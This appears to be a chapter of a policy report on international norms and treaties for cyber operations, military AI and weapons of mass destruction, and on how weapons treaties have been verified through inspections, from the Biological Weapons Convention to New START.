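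EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* predicts that the mechanism's permanence will resolve less than promised, because the old disagreements have carried over along with the eleven norms. Some states think the existing norms are enough and only need to be implemented, while Russia wants a treaty. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information-security association, stresses Russia's demand for legally binding agreements. Western governments have long suspected that Russia's idea of "information security" includes control over what people may read.

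The UN's most practical product so far is the directory of contacts it opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomat and a technical official whom others can reach about a serious incident, and the UN sends test messages to see whether they answer. More than 110 states had joined by 2025. Membership is voluntary and a contact has no duty to help, but a country under attack at least knows whom to write to. Russia also wants to improve the directory, so the rival camps could probably work on it together.

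### The convention against cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a treaty that covers crime, not states' own cyber operations. Russia proposed it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Parties must criminalise offences such as hacking and online fraud. They must also help one another preserve and hand over electronic evidence, for other serious crimes as well as cybercrimes, and keep a contact point open around the clock.

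About 70 countries signed the UN cybercrime convention when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and Britain but not the United States. States can still sign in New York until 31 December 2026. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and it is probably not in force yet. The UN's convention against corruption took 21 months to collect its first 30 ratifications, and at that pace the cybercrime convention would reach 40 in early 2028.

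If the treaty works, it could support the norm about territory, because a government that receives a formal request with evidence can no longer plausibly deny knowing about a gang. But a party may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and a government that shelters hackers can use that exception. Human rights groups and technology companies also fear that repressive governments will use the treaty to get data about their critics.

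### Four commitments on military AI

Norms for military AI are newer than those for cyber operations, but there are already many. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) call them a "crowded landscape" in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*. Four commitments matter most here.

| | Who agreed | Wording | Binding? | How others would see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | The United States and China, in matching official summaries | Maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Probably not before a launch |
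| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both leaders, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent | Humans "always" involved in military decisions that AI makes | No | A strike looks the same either way |
| REAIM summits, 2023–2026 | About 60 countries in 2023 and in 2024; 35 in 2026 | AI must follow international law, with suitable human involvement | No | Mostly from what states say about themselves |
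| UN talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | The parties to a weapons convention, by consensus | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Undecided | There is no rule to breach yet |

The Lima statement is the narrowest and the most believable. Each government published the commitment in its own summary of the meeting, and the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022. It also requires little of them, since no leader wants to lose the final say to a machine or have a computer start a nuclear war by mistake. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that warns leaders of an attack, where an error could be just as dangerous.

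The Shenzhen understanding is wider and much vaguer. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the meeting, and neither government appears to have published a joint text. AsiaOne quotes him giving two versions in that interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered an offensive but let software choose a thousand targets would satisfy the second version and probably break the first. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*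 (2026). The idea is therefore consistent with China's stated position, but Xi's general statement does not confirm the understanding.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in 2023. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action". REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* gives the blueprint's central demand, that AI applications "must be developed, deployed and used in accordance with international law", which states were already obliged to do. The blueprint also calls for human control over the actions that inform and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons. This covers what the Lima wording leaves out, but China did not endorse the blueprint. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China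 did not.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The only talks that might lead to a treaty are about autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. States have held these talks for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on arms such as blinding lasers.

In October 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of AI weapons treaty negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution in New York. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) treats the vote as a sign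 of broad support for controls.

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. All 128 parties have to agree, so each of the three had a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last night:

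1. The majority began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. To win over Russia and the United States, it gave up the protocol for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
3. At about two in the morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

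Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a setback, while the Swiss chair called it a significant achievement. The parties promised to develop rules within two years, which is more than they had before, but any one of them can still stop those rules from becoming law.

### What a human in the loop can add

In his CNAS report, Danzig doubts that a human in the loop offers much protection. Better drafting of these promises would not answer that doubt. If he is right, states could keep all of them and be hardly any safer.

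An American strike in 2026 supports him. On 28 February, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite a Military Times investigation into the likely cause. It reported that the Pentagon's AI targeting system had processed old data that still listed the building as part of a military compound, and that the people involved deferred to the system. If that account is right, the human involvement that Bessent's wording requires did not prevent the strike.

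The best-known case on the other side is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. But he had reasons independent of the satellite system: he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He also had a few minutes to think.

A human check is therefore worth having when the person has another source of information, time to use it and permission to refuse. Danzig's doubt applies most strongly to fast targeting, where all three are usually missing, and less to a nuclear launch, where governments can insist on them. None of the four commitments in the table states these conditions. Including them would make a norm more demanding for armies and more meaningful.

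It would be hard to verify that armies were keeping a promise to have people review strikes before approving them. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained people on both sides can repeat, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds nothing comparable for AI systems. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a captain could see whether a Soviet ship had aimed its guns, but a Chinese officer cannot see whether an American colonel read the file before approving a strike. Armies could at least publish their approval procedures and investigate bad strikes openly, so that outsiders could compare this evidence with the promise.

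### Do norms lead to law or replace it?

Supporters of norms argue that states get used to an idea while it commits them to little, and later write it into a treaty. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* makes a mild version of this argument, calling the REAIM summits and a parallel American-led declaration "incubators" for policy. They preceded a 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI. That resolution isn't binding either, so this example shows one non-binding step leading to another.

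Older examples show more clearly how voluntary norms can become binding. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty made this binding. The IAEA already had voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents before Chernobyl, which evidently helped governments adopt the notification convention only five months after the accident.

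Critics reply that a norm can reduce pressure for a treaty by giving governments credit for acting without the burden of a commitment. The cyber norms were voluntary in 2015 and are still voluntary. In Geneva, the weaker text let the United States and Russia join an agreement that binds them to nothing. These cases offer some evidence that voluntary options prevent binding ones, but they don't prove it. Russia could have vetoed the stronger text if there had been no weaker alternative, and the talks might have ended with no mandate at all. States also can't be neatly divided into those that prefer norms and those that prefer treaties. Russia demands binding rules for cyberspace but refused even the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons.

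The rule that every state must agree seems a bigger obstacle than norms, but states can avoid it by negotiating elsewhere. Wan and colleagues recommend the route that produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A group of states frustrated by vetoes in the same convention in Geneva started separate talks outside it. They committed to a goal and a two-year deadline, allowed voting and let campaign groups take part. The treaty's 111 members do not include the United States, Russia or China.

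Wan and colleagues argue that the Convention on Cluster Munitions has damaged the reputation of anyone who uses the weapons. There is some evidence for this. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 and blamed the political environment. But Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared Russia. The stigma seems to discourage sales in peacetime but fade when a state thinks it needs the weapon. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage exporters and smaller armies, but it would do little about the rivals whose carelessness worries Danzig.

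Legal force alone does not guarantee much either. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. For a state deciding whether to cheat, a treaty without oversight may differ little from a norm.

The interests of the strongest states may best explain which norms became law. Neither superpower had much use for bombs in orbit, which were expensive and less accurate than ordinary missiles, and both wanted to hear about reactor accidents. By contrast, the leading cyber powers value access to each other's networks, and the leading armies want weapons that act faster than people can. If this explanation is right, human control over nuclear launches is a better candidate for a treaty than human involvement in every strike, and diplomats with limited time could start there by extending the Lima wording to the software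 that warns of an attack.

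## What weapons treaties have achieved with and without inspection

Governments have treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but check compliance in different ways. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has its own inspectorate, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missile bases under the New START treaty.

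| | BWC, in force 1975 | CWC, in force 1997 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force 1970 | New START, in force 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons | The same for chemical weapons, and using them | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had tested one by 1967 | More than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on either side |
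| What states must declare | Nothing regularly; annual reports are voluntary | Weapons, weapons plants, and civilian plants handling listed chemicals | All nuclear material, for states without weapons | Numbers, types and locations of missiles, bombers and launchers |
| Who inspects | Nobody | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The IAEA | The other party |
| What follows a finding | A complaint to the UN Security Council | Loss of treaty rights, or referral to the UN | A report to the Security Council | Talks in a joint commission |
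| Record | A vast secret Soviet programme | All declared stocks destroyed; Syria went on using chemical weapons | Nine nuclear powers; several members cheated and one left | Inspections stopped in 2020; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet programme

The BWC prohibits anything relevant to biological weapons unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and quantities. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), from a series of daily reports on the convention's meetings, calls this the general purpose criterion. Under this rule, a state may keep a flask of anthrax to develop vaccines but not to make weapons. The rule also covers any new pathogen that somebody invents, but an outsider who finds the flask still has to work out what it is for.

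The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors and began greatly expanding its biological weapons work at about the time it signed. In April 1979 workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Dhawan and colleagues recount that the machines then ran as usual for several hours. Soviet authorities officially counted 96 cases and 66 deaths and blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

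American intelligence analysts concluded in 1980 that the anthrax had come from the plant. Some allies and independent experts called their evidence thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the US government on such weapons, at first found the meat story plausible but changed his mind after he was able to investigate in the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and colleagues, shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that military researchers were responsible.

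The accident exposed one plant. Two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992, revealed the size of the programme, which included smallpox and missiles to carry it. The United States had voiced suspicions a decade earlier, but it lacked proof, and the convention gave it no good way to get any. A party can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Wasil and colleagues, who include this case in their comparison of five agreements, write that the programme's existence came to light only with the defectors, but given the earlier suspicions, this is true only of its scale.

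Sverdlovsk also shows how a ban can discourage the accident reports that Danzig wants. The Soviet government could not have told anyone the truth about the anthrax without admitting that it had breached the treaty.

In 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to its biological sites. Foreign teams visited several civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits had stopped by the mid-1990s. The US government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

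### Reports that few people read

In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on their high-security laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. Wasil and colleagues describe the reports as required, but successive conferences have only "urged" or "called upon" states to send them. According to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the head of the convention's support unit told delegates in August 2025 that the reports are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification.

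Until 2021, no more than half of the parties reported in any year, according to *BWC confidence building measures*. CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025) gives 117 reports for 2025 by early December, the sixth record in a row. That is 62% of the 189 parties. The number of states that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, after the support unit had trained officials in most member countries.

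It is less clear that anyone learns much from the reports. About two-thirds of the states that had reported by August 2025 kept their reports from the public. Other governments can read them, but when the support unit asked officials at a 2024 workshop how often they did, 29% of the roughly 60 who answered said never, 30% said hardly ever, and only 7% said regularly. The forms have barely changed since 1991. A state can also leave a secret weapons laboratory out of its report, as the Soviet Union did.

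### The inspection protocol of 2001

After the Cold War the parties tried to add inspections. A group of experts called VEREX studied possible methods in the early 1990s, and a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. (Wasil and colleagues attribute the protocol to VEREX, which had finished its work by then.) By 2001 the chairman had cut a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. It would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them, and allowed states to request an investigation if they suspected a breach.

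On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text of the protocol and said that no amendments could save it. His argument, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), rests mainly on a comparison with chemical weapons. Their ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so a treaty can list the plants and send inspectors to each. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of these facilities, and the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered a nearly random selection of them, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those covered.

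Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories and declares 500, and inspectors visit 100 of the declared ones each year. If the one illegal laboratory is no more or less likely than the others to be on the list, the chance that inspectors enter it at least once in ten years is

0.05 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 4.5%

A government that was cheating would leave it off the list, and the chance from routine visits would then be zero.

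Mahley also feared that visits would expose commercial secrets and American defences against germ weapons. Wasil and colleagues give ineffectiveness as the American reason in one place and commercial secrecy in another, and Mahley gave both in his speech. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that, as part of this defence work, the United States had secretly assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts and had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, both to study the threat. The government considered the projects legal, but they would have been awkward to explain to inspectors.

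His argument is strong against routine visits but weaker against investigations of a suspected site, which would not depend on chance. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated President Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said that his administration would have embraced it. But American consent might not have been enough. Mahley quoted other delegations that wanted existing export control groups dissolved once the protocol took effect, which those groups' members were very unlikely to accept.

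### What the working group must settle

The parties did not return seriously to verification for 21 years. In 2022 they set up a working group, which operates by consensus and must report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. It failed to finish its work in December 2025. At that month's annual meeting of all the parties, delegates could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and the United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they adopted their report on the first of three planned days.

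By the end of August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the working group's text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The percentage flatters them, since nobody is bound by any paragraph until everybody accepts the whole. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. These are the main points still in dispute:

- Trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to export biological equipment to them, and exporters insist on deciding for themselves. The related argument over economic sanctions is probably the hardest of all.
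- Legal force. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Other delegations reply that a voluntary system would not verify anything.
- Scope. In February the United States wanted future talks on verification to concentrate on the bans themselves. Others want them to cover every article, including the one on sharing technology. Delegates settled most of the wording in August.
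- Control. Delegates disagree about which decisions should need consensus, and about how much the annual meeting should be allowed to decide.
- Money. The United States has resisted letting a fund for poorer members take contributions from donors that are not parties, such as the European Union.

Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If adopted, the draft would create one body to advise on science, another to organise assistance, and a further working group to discuss verification, but it would not provide for inspectors.

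In a speech to the UN in September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly promised that the United States would help to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with a new AI system for checking compliance, which he said "everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, treats the promise mainly as a political opening. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, find that proposals to use AI to detect weapons programmes are largely untested. They see more immediate uses in routine work, such as spotting inconsistencies in a country's own reports. Software could read the annual reports that officials ignore, but it could not find laboratories that countries leave out of them.

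### How chemical inspections work

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them. It must also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists. These range from nerve agents like sarin, through their main ingredients, to industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the declarations with the tanks, pipes and records on site. About 5,000 industrial plants are open to inspection and the OPCW visits around 240 a year. That averages one visit per plant about every 21 years, though inspectors visit riskier plants more often.

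Inspectors also watched the destruction of the declared weapons. Eight countries had declared 72,304 tonnes, nearly 94% of it Russian or American. The original deadline was 2007, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, after long arguments with local residents about burning nerve agents near their homes. Despite the delay, the inspectors could confirm that the weapons were gone, which nobody has been able to do for the Soviet germ stocks.

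Routine visits cover only what a country declares. For hidden weapons the convention provides challenge inspections:

1. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another party's territory, declared or not.
2. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
3. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, and it may not refuse them.
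4. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it may cover up equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Meanwhile the inspectors can monitor traffic leaving the site.

With the shortest notice, access can come five days after the warning. That is enough time to hide documents, but probably not to remove every trace of a nerve agent.

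No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim to have been cleared. It might also retaliate with a challenge of its own. Each year without a challenge makes the first request look more hostile, and the threat of a surprise visit now deters less than the negotiators intended.

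### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia persuaded its ally Bashar al-Assad to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, and foreign ships carried away the most dangerous of them. Removing them during a civil war was a remarkable result, but it owed a great deal to the threat of air strikes.

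Assad had not declared his entire chemical weapons programme, and his forces went on using sarin and chlorine. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed them for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, voted to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of attacks itself, and its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several more. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a light penalty for gassing civilians. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, compared with the 27 he had declared.

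By 2018 any government could read in the inspectors' reports what had happened in Syria, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. That April, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian chemical weapons sites without UN approval. The use of sarin seems to have stopped, although investigators later blamed government forces for smaller chlorine attacks.

The OPCW has even less power over Russia itself. In 2018 its laboratories confirmed the identity of the Novichok nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Wasil and colleagues report that in 2024 the OPCW found allegations of Russian chemical attacks in Ukraine "insufficiently substantiated". It has since confirmed tear gas, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples from Ukrainian trenches, but has not said who used it. Penalties have come from individual governments. Asharq Al-Awsat's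 *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Novichok attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

Nuclear inspection is easier in one respect, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must account to the IAEA for all their nuclear material. Inspectors check the books, weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved it. They aim to notice in time if enough for a bomb is missing, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is ready for use in a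 weapon, the agency tries to detect the loss within about a month.

Accounting has limits at very large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing without showing up in the accounts. Inspectors use cameras and seals partly to cover this gap.

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors checked mainly what a state had declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors checked its reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found it in order. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. Other secret plants were enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the Americans had used in 1945 and then abandoned as wasteful. The IAEA discovered this only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq.

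The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must describe their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment, not just their nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for tiny particles shed by enrichment plants, which show how highly the uranium was enriched. The protocol is in force in about 140 states, but it is voluntary, so the states that worry others most can stay out. Iran applied it without ratifying it and has stopped doing so twice.

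Iran shows what inspectors do well. In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors took samples and pieced together a history of undeclared work, which gave the Security Council grounds for sanctions from 2006. Under a 2015 deal, Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium so far that it would have needed about a year to make enough for a bomb, up from two or three months. That lengthened the response window, the time other states have to respond to a breakout after detecting it. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to it, and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the levels the deal had allowed. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms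 of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

### North Korea's departure

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in during 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's chemical analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium several times and had more than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

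The NPT allows a member to leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. That bargain collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. It said this would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of the notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

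Lawyers still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid, since it was in breach of the treaty when it left. The Security Council did not punish the withdrawal, and imposed sanctions only after North Korea's missile and nuclear tests in 2006. In 2009, after North Korea had tested a second bomb, the Council declared that a state leaving the NPT remains responsible for earlier violations.

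### New START

American and Russian negotiators had an easier task than the IAEA, because each side already knew that the other had nuclear weapons and wanted to know only how many were ready for use. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, the hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the covered warheads. The treaty also required a database of every missile and bomber, and both sides promised not to obstruct the satellites used for monitoring. Together, these measures made it very risky to exceed the limits by much. The two sides carried out 328 inspections. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420.

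Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020, when the United States and Russia paused them because of COVID-19. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the whole treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues date the end of Russian cooperation with inspections to 2023 in their summary and to August 2022 in their main text. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits, but early in 2025 American officials could no longer say whether it had stayed below the warhead limit throughout 2024. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

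### Three ways a treaty can fail

These cases include undetected cheating, detected cheating that goes unpunished, and lawful exit. Each needs a different remedy, and inspection mainly addresses undetected cheating.

The Soviet biological weapons programme and Iraq's nuclear weapons project before 1991 went largely undetected. Wasil and colleagues conclude from cases like these that inspection powers have been vital, and that their absence undermined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). This is broadly right, but routine inspectors have seldom been the first to discover a violation. Defectors revealed the Soviet programme, Iraq's project came to light after its defeat in the Gulf War, and exiles revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz. The clearest exception is North Korea, where inspectors discovered the violation while checking figures the government had just given them. Inspectors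 have been better at proving violations that were already suspected. The BWC has no inspectors to do this, so the dispute over the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk lasted more than a decade.

Syria's chemical attacks became public knowledge and went almost unpunished. More inspectors would have changed little, because the obstacle to punishment was Russia's veto. A partial remedy may be to give decisions to a body where no single country can block them, such as the one that voted to let the OPCW name culprits. Governments can also agree on penalties in advance. The 2015 deal with Iran let any one of its main parties restore UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025, when Iran already had years of experience living under American sanctions.

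Lawful exit is the hardest to prevent, because few governments will sign a treaty they can never leave. The end of New START broke no rule. The United States left the Iran deal, which was not a treaty, and North Korea left the NPT, and neither faced an automatic penalty. A treaty can still make leaving less attractive, for instance by requiring a state to give longer notice or return equipment it obtained as a member. The NPT requires three months' notice, which is short for a state that already has a reactor and a store of spent fuel.

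### What would have happened without the treaties?

India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined the NPT, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 190 countries that did join, only North Korea has since built them, after leaving. This comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out to keep the option of a bomb. Most members had no such wish and would probably have no bomb today even if the treaty had never existed.

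Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study by estimating how inclined each state was to join treaties in general. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count, but a state's general willingness to join treaties is an imperfect guide to how much its government wants a bomb. American pressure also stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s. The treaty made that pressure easier to justify, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

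It is also unclear how much the CWC contributed to the destruction of chemical stockpiles. Congress ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Much of the 72,304 tonnes might therefore have been destroyed without the convention. It probably mattered more for the last few thousand tonnes and for countries with smaller stockpiles. It also provided inspectors to witness the destruction.

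The evidence is thinnest for biological weapons. CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping them from becoming widespread. But *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, three years before he signed the convention. The Soviet Union also signed it, and built more biological weapons. So the treaty made little difference to what either superpower did. It may have influenced some other members, who could cite the ban when their generals asked for germ weapons, but such conversations leave few records.

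Inspections might have changed Soviet behaviour even without catching any cheating. Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a lie and that they were racing a hidden American programme. Regular visits to the former US germ weapons plants might have persuaded them otherwise. But Soviet generals might have carried on anyway, because they had a weapon their rival had given up.

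## Why limits on dual-use technologies are hard to inspect

The United States rejected inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn about its defences against germ weapons. Other governments have turned inspectors away for similar reasons, including some that had no banned weapons to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk of exposing military secrets is the main obstacle to arms control.

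The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals who agreed to arm less could settle their disputes on the same terms for less money, but they seldom agree. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect. However, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

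### How much openness a deal needs

A deal is possible only if a state can safely allow enough openness for a rival to detect cheating.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They could not police the ban by satellite, because the launchers could be moved at night. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology and radar. The CIA advised giving up on-site inspection. The two sides eventually agreed on short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country. American officials knew that the Soviet Union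 could still hide some violations, but they thought the treaty would let them detect enough.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the agency that had hidden the programmes. That agency also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would therefore have shown Saddam's enemies how to reach him. American officials, however, took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

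Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in believing that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem. The United States invaded even though Iraq had let inspectors into the palaces in the last months before the invasion and they had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

### The model behind the argument

Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. In each period a secret effort produces the weapon with probability p. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability d. The effort costs C. G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught without it, and S is the value of the deal, which the cheat loses if the weapon appears or the watcher detects the effort. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state keeps its promise if

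[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − C

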